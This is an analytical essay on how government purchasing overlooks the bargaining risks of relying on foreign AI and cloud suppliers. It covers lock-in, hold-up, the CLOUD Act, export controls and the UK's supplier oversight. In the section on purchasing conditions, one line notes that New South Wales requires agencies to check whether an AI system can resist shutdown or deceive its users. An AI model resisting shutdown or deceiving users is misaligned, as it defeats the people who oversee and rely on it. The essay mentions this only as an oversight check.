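# How government purchasing and IT policy overlook the bargaining risks of foreign AI

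## How reliance on a supplier turns into bargaining power

Governments that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rent it from a small number of foreign companies. They use it to draft letters, sort case files, write software and look for weaknesses in their own networks. The purchase usually reaches officials as a contract to put out to tender, a move to the cloud or a step in a digitalisation programme. Every system that a ministry builds on one company's product makes that company harder to leave, so the ministry enters each negotiation in a weaker position than the last. Often no one is responsible for assessing this loss of bargaining power.

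The *supplier* is the company that provides the software, cloud service or AI model. Its *home government* is the government whose laws bind it, usually that of the United States. *Framing* is how an organisation classifies a decision, which determines who makes it, what questions they must answer and what they may ignore. *Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more without an agreement. It depends on each side's *outside option*, the best it can do if it walks away.

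### What a government buys when it buys AI

A *frontier AI model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, consists of an enormous set of numbers, its trained parameters, and needs many specialised chips to run. The developer normally keeps the parameters to itself, so a government gets only access to the model. When an official types a question, the department's software sends it over a network to a data centre, which runs the model and returns the answer. A *hyperscaler*, one of the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, is often an intermediary between the developer and the department.

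Control over this chain is divided. One company may supply the chips, another own the data centre, and a third train the model and decide which versions stay on sale. A department can hold a contract with only one of them and still depend on all three. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain more finely, from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications, and concludes that almost no country can control all of it. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the think tanks behind the study, take donations from large American technology companies, but the evidence of concentration does not rest on their study alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. It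 adds that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

A ministry can usually keep running licensed software on its own machines during a quarrel with the maker, at least for a while, but rented access to a hosted model ends when the host stops providing it. Leicht, a policy analyst, points out in *Import Imperatives* that a country cannot stockpile AI capability. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own computers, are the exception. Leicht also finds that, under ordinary commercial terms, buyers can rarely enforce the conditions of access, have little room to negotiate how the supplier treats sensitive data, and have little assurance that work built around one developer's model will carry over to another's. The developers are young companies still experimenting with their prices and the range of models they offer.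 Some governments also sign a *memorandum of understanding*, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no enforceable duties.

### What the home government can do

A supplier can raise its prices or retire a product on its own. Its home government can also affect the customer by giving orders to the supplier. *Cut-off power* is the ability of a supplier or its home government to stop a service. *Data-access power* is the home government's ability to compel a supplier to hand over a customer's data.

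Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, shows that the power to cut off a service and the power to access its data rest on different American laws and call for different protection, though public debate often conflates them. Cut-off power works mainly through sanctions and export controls. Sanctions let the US Treasury make it unlawful for American firms to deal with a named person or body, while export controls let the Commerce Department bar the supply of American technology by destination, use or the user's nationality. Data-access power works through criminal warrants and surveillance law. A service that stores its files in Frankfurt can still be cut off if its updates come from Seattle, and data held by a European-owned provider can still be within American reach if an American subcontractor can open it.

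The best-known source of data-access power is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 during a dispute over whether an American warrant reached e-mails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It amended the Stored Communications Act to require technology companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a warrant, wherever the data are stored. The Supreme Court then declared the Microsoft case moot (Congressional Research Service, 2018). If handing over the data would break another country's law, the CLOUD Act offers a way to resolve the conflict based on comity, or respect for foreign sovereignty.

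Conversely, another part of the Act lets the United States sign agreements under which a foreign government may ask American companies directly for data in cases of serious crime. Under the conditions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018), the request may not target Americans, and the US executive must first find that the foreign country's law protects privacy and civil liberties adequately. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force.

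Opinions differ on how much the Act should trouble a foreign government. A special report from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada (BSIA, 2026) cites Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate as confirmation that American companies must comply with valid American demands. It objects that some of those demands would rest on standards that Canada's Supreme Court has rejected. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, calls the law "misread and underused". These views are compatible, because the Act works through legal process in particular cases and gives no general access to a foreign ministry's files, but a company that receives a valid demand must eventually comply. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the American government require a provider to help it secretly monitor foreigners abroad.

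Suppliers respond with the *sovereign cloud*, a cloud service sold with added local control over location, staff, encryption keys or ownership. According to Chavez, these products make a cut-off slower and harder to hide, though no contract overrides a sanctions order. Encryption is more effective against data access, because a supplier can hand over only scrambled files if the customer alone holds the key. It protects data used with AI less well than stored data, because a model has to read a text to answer a question about it. Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes them, is narrowing that gap but has not closed it.

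### From open competition to hold-up

Reliance on a supplier would matter much less if a government could switch quickly, but buyers often cannot. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) describes how a contract changes the market around it. Several companies may bid at the outset, and their competition protects the buyer. After choosing a supplier, a department connects its records to the new service, rewrites its procedures, trains its staff, checks the model's output against its legal duties and gets security approval for the whole arrangement. Much of that work has no value with another company's product. Williamson calls this *asset specificity*, the extent to which an owner cannot redeploy an asset to another use or user without loss.

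Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but investment specific to the chosen supplier leaves only a few parties to bargain with each other, both during the contract and at renewal. The losing bidders can still make offers, but the buyer must now add the cost of switching to their price. Some of this investment is visible from the start, while some builds up unnoticed as people learn on the job, so even a careful tender cannot list all of it in advance.

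Complex contracts are always incomplete because people cannot foresee every event, so they cannot fully remove the danger by fixing price and quality in advance. AI makes this worse, since a contract for one model may barely cover the model that replaces it a few months later. When something happens that the contract does not cover and the stakes are high, the party with less to lose can insist on new terms. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Williamson holds that most people do what they say most of the time, and that the trouble comes from the exceptions. Firms that fear hold-up sign long contracts with credible commitments on both sides, or they merge with the supplier. Governments can hardly buy a foreign AI developer, but they have another option. Williamson notes in a footnote that specificity is partly a matter of design, so a buyer can order a less tailored product at some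 sacrifice in performance.

A *switching cost* is everything a buyer must spend or give up to move from one supplier to another, and *lock-in* is the state of a buyer whose switching cost is so high that it stays even on worse terms. Because locked-in customers are profitable, suppliers compete hard to win them with introductory offers and prices that may be below cost. Klemperer (2005) calls the resulting pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later high prices, so the buyer pays no more over the life of the product than it would have paid without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer add in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that this kind of competition can be fiercer than ordinary competition.

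Lock-in is not necessarily a net loss, because a department that gets AI almost free in its first year may be receiving compensation in advance for higher prices later. Klemperer doubts that the early discount usually offsets the later prices, since switching costs raise suppliers' profits in most models, but he concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence. He also notes that the pattern of early discounts followed by higher prices is clearest where sellers negotiate prices individually, as they do in large government contracts. Governments also face two difficulties that other buyers do not. The discount arrives in one year's budget and the higher price in another's, perhaps under a different minister. And no discount can compensate for the powers of the supplier's home government, because the supplier does not hold those powers and cannot give them up to win a contract.

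### The price at which leaving pays

The strength of lock-in can be put as a condition. A buyer does better to stay as long as

new price ≤ alternative's price + yearly value lost by moving + switching cost ÷ years of use

where the prices are yearly and "years of use" means the period over which the buyer spreads the cost of moving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department pays £10m a year for an AI service and that a rival also charges £10m. The rival's product is worth £2m a year less to the department, moving would cost £30m, and the department plans for five years. Staying costs five times the new price. Leaving costs £50m in fees, £10m in lost value and £30m for the move, or £90m in all. The supplier can therefore charge up to £18m a year before leaving pays.

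| Invented case | Alternative's price | Value lost per year | Switching cost per year | Highest price before leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the department builds anything | £10m | £2m | £0m | £12m |
| Moving costs £30m, five years of use | £10m | £2m | £6m | £18m |
| Moving costs £30m, two years of use | £10m | £2m | £15m | £27m |
| Moving costs £30m, ten years of use | £10m | £2m | £3m | £15m |
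| Moving costs £10m, five years of use | £10m | £2m | £2m | £14m |

In the main example, the supplier can raise its annual price by £8m. Of that, £2m reflects a better product, and the supplier could have charged it from the beginning. It can charge the other £6m only because the department has built on the service, and over five years this adds up to £30m, the cost of moving. A department that looks only as far as a two-year budget will tolerate a price of £27m, because at any lower price it would not recover the cost of moving within two years.

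The £18m is a ceiling, not a forecast. An existing contract may hold the price down for years. Klemperer explains that a supplier charging old and new customers the same price must keep it low enough to attract new ones. A rival may also pay part of the department's switching costs. If it contributed £20m, the ceiling would fall to £14m. Suppliers have to guess where the ceiling is, and one that guesses too high loses the customer. The department may not know either, because switching costs, as Klemperer observes, are usually not directly observable. A public body that has never estimated its own cannot tell whether to accept or refuse a price increase.

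A supplier can take the same margin without changing the price. It can withdraw a support tier, bundle products the department does not want, serve an older model, give less notice of changes, or claim wider rights over the department's data. The department is better off staying as long as it values the loss at less than £8m a year. Price comparisons seldom show such changes.

The formula also assumes that the old service keeps running until the new one works. If it stops overnight, the department loses the full value of the service until a replacement is built, and that loss can far exceed the cost of moving. The threat of a cut-off can therefore extract more than any price negotiation could.

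### From firms to states

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the political version of this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study prompted by Nazi Germany's dealings with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Trade benefits both sides, so both lose if it stops, though not necessarily equally. A small country that does much of its trade with a large one could be ruined by an interruption that the large one would barely notice, so the large country can ask for political favours in return for continuing to trade. In Hirschman's account, this power depends on the small country needing the trade more than the large one does and being unable to find another partner easily.

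Hirschman studies pairs of trading countries, while Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) examines the networks that carry money and information. New users tend to join hubs that already have many connections, because those hubs are cheaper, more useful or better informed, so connections become increasingly concentrated there. Businesses build these networks for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. Farrell and Newman distinguish a *panopticon effect*, in which the state reads what passes through the hub, from a *chokepoint effect*, in which it denies others the use of the hub. Data-access power and cut-off power are the same two effects seen from the customer's side. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor's use of its position in a network to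 gain a bargaining advantage over others who depend on it.

Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the First National City Bank of New York. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its allies could both read its traffic and shut others out, a power the founders had not meant to create.

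Farrell and Newman argue that a state can turn its position in a network into bargaining power only if domestic laws and institutions let it give orders to the hub. In 2019 they judged that the United States could read internet communications but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off from them. It now has such institutions for AI models. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

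The theory's fit with AI is less certain than that episode suggests. Farrell and Newman exempt commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no shared network. SWIFT became more useful to each bank as others joined, whereas one ministry gains little from another ministry's use of the same model. Frontier AI tends towards a few suppliers mainly because the models are expensive to train and run, so a customer who leaves does not have to persuade others to leave too.

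### Higher prices, squeezed supply and cut-off

Leicht divides the risks to an importing country into three levels and says governments must specify which one each policy addresses. The mildest is higher prices. The supplier acts like a greedy software company, charging more each year or withholding the full version of its product. The remedies are competition and software that lets a department switch models.

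Squeezed supply is a separate risk, which Leicht compares to the behaviour of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Running a model takes computing power, and the owner can use the same chips to train the next model or serve customers at home. An exporter might therefore ration foreign access even without hostile intent, and could cite a shortage that the contract does not cover. Being able to switch models helps little if every supplier is short of chips. Importers need data centres in several places and under several owners, and perhaps some of their own, which costs much more than a portability clause.

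The most extreme risk is a sudden cut-off, comparable to Russia's use of energy. Leicht thinks no importer can rule this out at a bearable price. As a fallback, a country can keep secure facilities for its most sensitive work and maintain access to a somewhat weaker developer, such as the French company Mistral. Leicht favours importing American models and has co-written proposals for an American programme to promote their export, so his confidence that good contracts can contain most of the danger should be treated with some caution. His classification of the risks is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion. The price formula describes the mildest level of risk well, but it only partly describes restricted supply and hardly describes a sudden cut-off at all.

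### What the other side stands to lose

Suppliers also depend on their customers. A supplier that mistreats a government loses the contract when the government finally leaves, and other customers notice. Frontier developers are poorly placed to withstand this because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, they carry heavy debts relative to their income and compete in a market where no one's lead is secure. A full cut-off would do even more harm. Leicht calls it a nuclear option that would destroy the exporting country's credibility and the exporting companies' business for a long time. Customers also look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the cables that carried the world's commercial messages, and Germany tried to develop wireless telegraphy to get round it.

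Liberal scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, concluded from this that mutual dependence makes coercion less effective and that lopsided networks even out over time. Farrell and Newman reply that the opposite happened in the networks they studied. Hirschman's asymmetry helps decide which view applies in a given case. If a supplier had revenue of £20bn a year, the department's £10m contract would be 0.05 per cent of its sales, and the department's threat to leave would carry little weight. A joint threat from a whole continent's ministries and companies would carry a great deal of weight.

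A supplier loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, but its home government may give that revenue little weight and order the cut-off for reasons of security or foreign policy. The order does not always have to take effect to do harm. In February 2026, as Chavez recounts, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was already appealing against the loss of its Swiss licence. MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation the next day, and the Treasury never completed the measure.

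## What procurement, cloud and digitalisation decisions ask, and what they leave out

The economics of lock-in explains how a government loses bargaining power, but not why it would let that happen. A finance ministry could estimate what leaving each large supplier would cost, and a cabinet could decide how much reliance on one country's companies it will bear. The claim that most governments do neither rests on five premises:

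1. Each system that a public body builds on one supplier's AI strengthens that supplier's bargaining position and increases the state's exposure to the supplier's home government.
2. Governments mostly decide on foreign AI as a procurement, a cloud migration or part of a digitalisation programme.
3. None of these framings obliges anyone to assess what the decision does to the bargaining position of the state as a whole.
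4. Officials short of time and money rarely assess what nobody requires them to assess.
5. By the time the loss shows, in a price rise or a threatened cut-off, reversing it costs much more than avoiding it would have.

Governments therefore become more dependent on foreign AI companies than they would have chosen to be if anyone had asked them, and they stay dependent.

The theory of switching costs and hold-up implies that reliance on a supplier gives it bargaining power, and that the buyer's loss of bargaining power is hard to reverse. If a department could replace one AI model with another in a few weeks, both claims would be much weaker as they apply to prices, but less so as they apply to a cut-off covering every American model.

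Some of the biggest arrangements are not purchases, which qualifies the claim about how governments decide. *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Turobov, 2025) mentions a Sovereign AI Unit, a computing deal with the chip company Nvidia and a pact with the United States among the UK government's recent announcements. These look more like industrial policy and diplomacy than tendering. But a ministry that wants to use a model still has to get access to it, usually by one of the three routes. The argument depends mostly on the other two claims, about what officials must assess and what they assess in practice.

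### Three ways to classify the same purchase

Suppose a tax authority wants an AI model to sort incoming letters. It can buy a letter-sorting service, switch on a model in the cloud it already rents, or include the model in a programme to modernise tax collection. The model may be the same in all three cases, but whether the decision is classed as procurement, cloud or digitalisation determines who signs and what they have to show first.

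| Framing | Who usually decides | Main test | Period considered | What can go unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A department's commercial team | Value for money | The contract | How many other public bodies rely on the same supplier |
| Cloud migration | IT, security and finance staff | Security and cost | The subscription term | Whether a foreign government could stop the service |
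| Digitalisation | Ministers and programme managers | A better public service | The programme's funding and deadlines | Whether reliance will make the supplier harder to regulate |

The table simplifies, and countries divide the work differently.

Value for money means the best balance of cost and quality over the life of a contract. In Britain, individual departments award the contracts, according to *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Their commercial teams take most of the decisions, often without advice from digital specialists. A careful buyer can include its own switching costs in the value-for-money test by adding the price of leaving to each bid, but costs that fall on other public bodies are harder to include. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty departments each find the same company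 £0.5m a year cheaper than its rival. Each passes the test by choosing the cheaper company, and together they save £10m a year. The test doesn't require any of them to consider what it would cost if all twenty services stopped in the same week, or whether the rival would still be bidding for government work in five years.

When a department moves to the cloud, it replaces machines it owns with a service it subscribes to. Security staff check whether intruders could get in, and finance staff compare the subscription with the cost of running a data centre. A service can pass both checks and still leave the department exposed to the supplier's home government, because the security check doesn't cover lawful orders to the supplier and the budget doesn't include a cut-off that has never happened. The National Audit Office wants departments to have more detailed advice on negotiating with the big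 cloud companies, but its examples are all commercial: pricing options, the length and flexibility of terms, and service levels. Departments often get AI through these companies too, since they sell models alongside storage and computing, and a department may be able to start using a company's models under its existing cloud agreement.

A digitalisation programme starts with a promise to the public, such as faster permits or shorter queues, and the people in charge succeed if the service opens on time. In *Time for governments to work towards digital sovereignty*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) report having seen governments choose speed over care because a tool was good, a supplier was friendly or a deadline was short. Ramos was chief of staff at the OECD, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation.

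Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, finds the same weakness in the European Commission's plans for AI in health care and public administration. Sinha argues that the Commission started with AI as the answer and left officials to find needs that fitted it. The paper compares this with the spread of digital identity systems over the past two decades. Only a handful of companies could meet the tenders for those systems, and they shaped what governments asked for, often in ways that weakened privacy. Sinha puts much of the blame on officials who relied on suppliers' expertise instead of examining the problem themselves.

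### Questions without an owner

The state's combined exposure is the hardest of the neglected questions to answer, even for a government that wants to. The United States had this difficulty with an American company, Anthropic, which the Department of Defense designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes how far the models had already spread by then, mostly in ways that a list of the government's contracts with Anthropic would have missed. Palantir, whose software the government was using in connection with operations involving Iran, had built Claude into its platforms. Microsoft offered it inside Copilot, and Amazon offered it inside Bedrock. Programmers had also used Claude Code to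 write software that nobody could later identify as machine-written.

The government announced its ban as a six-month phase-out and later relaxed it. Goodwin and Salem take the delay as a sign that the motive was institutional pressure and not a real security concern. A delay is also roughly what one would expect if the government could not yet do without the product. A foreign ministry would probably find it harder to trace the same model through its own systems, since it has less power over the companies.

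The supplier's home government is easier to identify, but the paperwork can obscure it. A local subsidiary, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations or Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, often signs the European contract, while American law binds its parent company. An official who checks only that the bidder is solvent, competent and established in Europe will find no problem.

The effect on later regulation is the most speculative of the three. Turobov argues that a government needs access to a model's parameters, training data and decision logic to check it for bias or legal compliance, and that a government renting AI gets this access only if the supplier agrees. Goodwin and Salem warn that when AI takes over part of an agency's work, officials' choices about how to configure the system become policy. Those choices are settled in a contract, without the public notice and comment that American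 law requires for a new regulation. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither shows that a government has softened a rule because it depended on a company the rule would affect. The relaxed ban on Anthropic comes closest, but the ban was a punishment rather than a regulation, and dependence is only one possible explanation for relaxing it.

### What Britain's auditors found

The National Audit Office's review, published in January 2025, drew on a decade of the office's own audits and on interviews with senior officials and large suppliers. It covers major purchases that change how government works, but not the simpler services and standard items that departments buy for daily operations. A subscription to an office chatbot could therefore fall outside the review, even though dependence can build up through such purchases.

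Britain spends at least £14 billion a year on digital programmes and technology. That figure comes from outside estimates, because the government could not supply a more precise one. About 6,000 civil servants work in the network that buys goods and services for central government, and 15 of them manage relations with its 19 largest digital suppliers. The central digital office had the technical expertise but no formal responsibility for buying.

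The National Audit Office found that commercial teams typically used generalist methods. They applied arrangements suited to standard goods or traditional outsourcing to programmes full of unknowns, and concentrated more on awarding contracts than on managing them afterwards. Some departments' heads of technology learned of a purchase only after the business case was approved or the contract signed. Commercial teams also cut requirements that specialists thought essential, such as reliability, security and interoperability, and counted the cuts as savings. Interoperability lets a department connect a rival's product later, so cutting it can save money in the tender but make leaving the supplier more expensive.

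The auditors found no shared strategic approach across government to the largest suppliers. Three companies held over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud services, and the review calls it "overly simplistic" to assume that departments can switch between them at will. Officials had negotiated memoranda of understanding under which a supplier treats the whole government as one customer when calculating volume discounts, and they regarded this as strategic management. But they lacked the data on future demand needed to use the government's full buying power. The government could thus seek discounts as a single customer, but it had no common plan for responding if one of these suppliers raised its prices or changed its terms.

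This is good evidence that nobody in Britain had the job of adding up the state's exposure, at least in early 2025. The auditors made eight recommendations, including a sourcing strategy to strengthen the government's position in negotiations with big technology companies. None of the eight mentions the laws of a supplier's home country. The review was devoted to the government's relationship with suppliers, which it treated as a matter of cost, skills and delivery.

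The auditors had reason to look there, because five large programmes had accumulated at least 29 years of delays in total and more than £3 billion in extra costs, at least 26 per cent over the original forecasts. An official who has worked on one of those programmes will worry more about whether a system works than about who might switch it off.

### How financial supervisors treat the same companies

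Banks rent computing from the same hyperscalers as ministries, but in finance the law makes someone responsible for the combined exposure. The law does this because if hundreds of banks rely on one cloud company, its failure can hit all of them at once, however carefully each has negotiated its contract. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government puts four cloud providers under watch by financial regulators* (2026), British regulators concluded in 2023 that no single firm could fully manage this risk.

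The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their information technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisors, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets (ESMA), collected data from these registers to decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They assessed how much the financial system relied on a supplier, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the market was and how wide a range of services it provided. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* sets out these criteria and names some of the companies.

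In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as the German firms Deutsche Telekom and SAP. One of the three authorities directly supervises each supplier as its Lead Overseer. One criterion for designation is how easily firms could replace the supplier. This is close to asking what outside option a buyer has, a question that a ministry's purchasing team does not usually have to answer.

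Britain's critical third parties regime reaches a similar result by a different legal route. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) says the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how essential the activities supported by those services are, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The financial regulators normally recommend a supplier, which then has about three months to respond. The Treasury generally decides within another three months, and Parliament does not vote on the designation.

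Designation gives the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) power to demand information, investigate, and make and enforce rules. Tech Monitor reports that suppliers must test their resilience and regularly assess themselves.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. The regime was also slow to arrive. A Bank of England committee had been watching the risk since 2017 and reliance on cloud companies in particular since 2018, eight years before the first cloud company came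 under supervision.

These regimes show that public authorities can choose to track shared dependence on a supplier. They count how many banks rent the same cloud service, though there may be no such count for ministries. But supervisors look for breakdowns and do not assess suppliers' bargaining power. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. That remit does not cover a hyperscaler that doubles its prices without interrupting its service. A supervisor can make a company prepare for an interruption, which would also help in a cut-off, but it cannot overrule an American sanctions order. Ministries could therefore adopt the financial regulators' counting method, but would have to add questions about price and foreign law.

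### What new AI rules require

Governments might have filled the gap with laws written for AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) made the broadest check so far, covering nineteen countries and the European Union. None of these hosted a frontier AI developer when the search closed on 30 July 2026. The researchers used only primary texts and extracted every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent when a completed search found none, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

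The 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills mapped contain 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Few duties apply to the companies that build the models. Six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and two of those apply to a model's developer, one in the European Union and one in South Korea. Among the jurisdictions mapped, only the EU places a binding duty on developers to report serious incidents.

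The researchers counted reliance on a few suppliers, market concentration and lock-in as large-scale risks if the risk came from AI, could impair all or part of a sector with serious consequences for the economy, and a named body was responsible for assessing it. By that test, they found only two provisions for monitoring the market rather than the models. Both come from 2024 reviews by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies.

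The mapping also suggests how old framings carry over into new policy. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies involved existed before AI became part of their work, and they mostly govern the organisations they already dealt with. A rule that passes through a data-protection or financial regulator is usually still triggered by the events it was designed for. An AI model failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may therefore trigger no duty, and a gradual loss of bargaining power is even less likely to trigger one.

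The mapping cannot show that officials ignore dependence, because Schwab and colleagues record what the texts require, not what people do. They excluded defence and national security, where a government would be most likely to discuss a foreign cut-off and least likely to publish its conclusions. Their severity threshold leaves out the ordinary erosion of a ministry's bargaining position, and they did not set out to cover general procurement law or the industrial strategies through which many countries try to build their own AI. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. Within these limits, the study supports the narrower claim that AI-specific rules have not given anyone outside a competition authority the task of monitoring dependence. If anyone else has that task, it is because purchasing rules assign it to them.

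### Purchasing as a lever

Defenders of procurement argue that buying rules can cover these risks, and sometimes do. Since 2019, Section 889 of that year's National Defense Authorization Act has barred US federal agencies from buying certain services from particular Chinese companies, for reasons of national security rather than value for money. Purchasing rules can therefore take account of a supplier's home country when a legislature wants them to. According to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, the Japanese government has screened telecommunications suppliers on security grounds through guidance whose target was unnamed but clear to everyone.

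Excluding a supplier makes sense when it comes from a rival power and the government can do without it. Exclusion offers little to a European or Asian ministry whose best options nearly all come from one ally. Such a ministry does not want to ban the ally's suppliers, and a list of forbidden companies does not help it judge how much reliance on them is too much.

Contract terms are more flexible. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, both former officials, would require every public purchase of digital services to include open standards, audit rights and the buyer's choice of where certain data are stored. For critical systems they add escrow, under which a third party holds the source code in case the supplier fails. They also want contracts to guarantee a workable exit and continued service during sanctions or political disputes, with penalties for breach. Governments buy enough to ask for a great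 deal, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh suggest that these clauses would become the market standard if twenty countries demanded them.

Turobov would go further and reserve a growing share of non-defence AI purchases for British firms. This could create alternatives that do not yet exist, though departments would presumably have to accept weaker or more expensive products in the meantime.

Some governments already use purchasing to impose conditions on AI. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, suppliers must meet testing requirements set out in check sheets, and officials must verify a system before release and after a major model update. New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether an AI system can resist shutdown or deceive its users. Schwab and colleagues note that the Japanese conditions bind only companies that sell to the government, but those are the companies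 that matter here. Governments that require these checks could also require officials to record what it would cost to replace the supplier.

A buyer can ask for the most before it chooses a supplier. But officials told the auditors that commercial teams in British departments can be reluctant to let technical specialists talk to suppliers at that stage. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that most governments sign lightly adapted versions of the supplier's own template. Leicht finds that buyers of frontier AI have little room to negotiate, which suggests that good drafting alone would gain a medium-sized ministry little. A supplier's promise of continuity also cannot bind its home government, as the two former officials concede when they call a contract that is unenforceable against a foreign statute "optimism". Purchasing terms can lower switching costs and limit price rises, but if the supply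 is cut off, they mainly give the buyer more time.

### Overlooking a risk and accepting it

A more basic objection is that officials may understand the risk and judge it worth taking. A health ministry could reasonably decide that better diagnosis now outweighs a small chance of losing the service later, and that an American supplier is still the safest available. Britain's record of overruns gives this objection some weight, since building systems to order to avoid dependence also carries risks.

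The remedy depends on whether officials overlooked a risk or accepted it. Officials who overlooked it need information and a duty to consider it. If they already had the information and accepted the risk, critics would have to show that the purchase isn't worth it. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both end in a signed contract.

A government that knowingly accepts a risk should have some evidence of the decision, such as an estimate of what leaving would cost, a fallback, a review date, and the name of someone with authority to decide for the whole state. The financial regimes produce such records. Britain's civilian purchasing did not appear to in January 2025, when the government could not say precisely how much it spent on technology. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh claim that most governments cannot say which digital services they use, on whose infrastructure, under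 which country's law and with what fallback. They cite experience rather than a survey, but if they are even roughly right, few governments can accept the risk knowingly. The lack of a published assessment does not prove that none was made, since some may be secret.

Many cases probably fit neither description. A purchasing officer may see that the department is the fifteenth to choose the same American company but have no authority to act on it. The department's own budget benefits from the savings, while much of the added exposure falls on other public bodies or on a later government. More training would not help that officer much, because choosing the more expensive rival would fail a value-for-money test that leaves out the benefit of lower exposure.

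## British public bodies and American cloud companies

Britain came to rely on two American cloud companies through a policy meant to weaken large suppliers. Around 2010, a handful of outsourcing firms ran much of the government's computing under long contracts. In 2012, ministers responded with G-Cloud, an online catalogue of pre-approved cloud products that they hoped would bring in smaller companies. The Cloud First policy followed in 2013. It requires central departments to use the public cloud (shared computing that a company rents to many customers) unless this is not possible.

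In 2024 the government counted 5,000 suppliers in the catalogue and classed 91 per cent of them as small or medium-sized. But according to Data Center Dynamics, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a consultant to the Cabinet Office's digital office, estimated that year that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each took about 45 per cent of the government's cloud spending, Google took 5 per cent, and all other suppliers shared the remaining 5 per cent.

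### How an open catalogue favoured two companies

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, examined public purchasing during an inquiry into cloud services that ended in 2025. According to the CMA's *Appendix K*, G-Cloud lists 31,000 products, and public bodies used it to buy £363 million of hosting in 2022-23. A buyer with a business case can award a contract directly, without asking suppliers to compete. Cabinet Office officials told the CMA that bodies already in the cloud had been less likely to hold a competition, because switching suppliers could involve data-transfer fees and engineering work. G-Cloud made it easy to choose a first supplier, but it did not reduce these switching costs.

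Reliance could also grow without a new purchase. Cloud companies charge by use, so staff can switch on an extra service under an existing contract. Prolinx, a smaller supplier, and former employees of the British company UKCloud told the CMA that staff at public bodies added services this way without a tender, often without their organisation's knowledge. Oracle complained that the law may stop an agency from accepting the short-term cost of switching to get a better price later. These critics had all competed with AWS and Microsoft, and the inquiry did not conclude that public purchasing was harming competition. Still, the practice Prolinx describes resembles the unnoticed investment in Williamson's account of hold-up.

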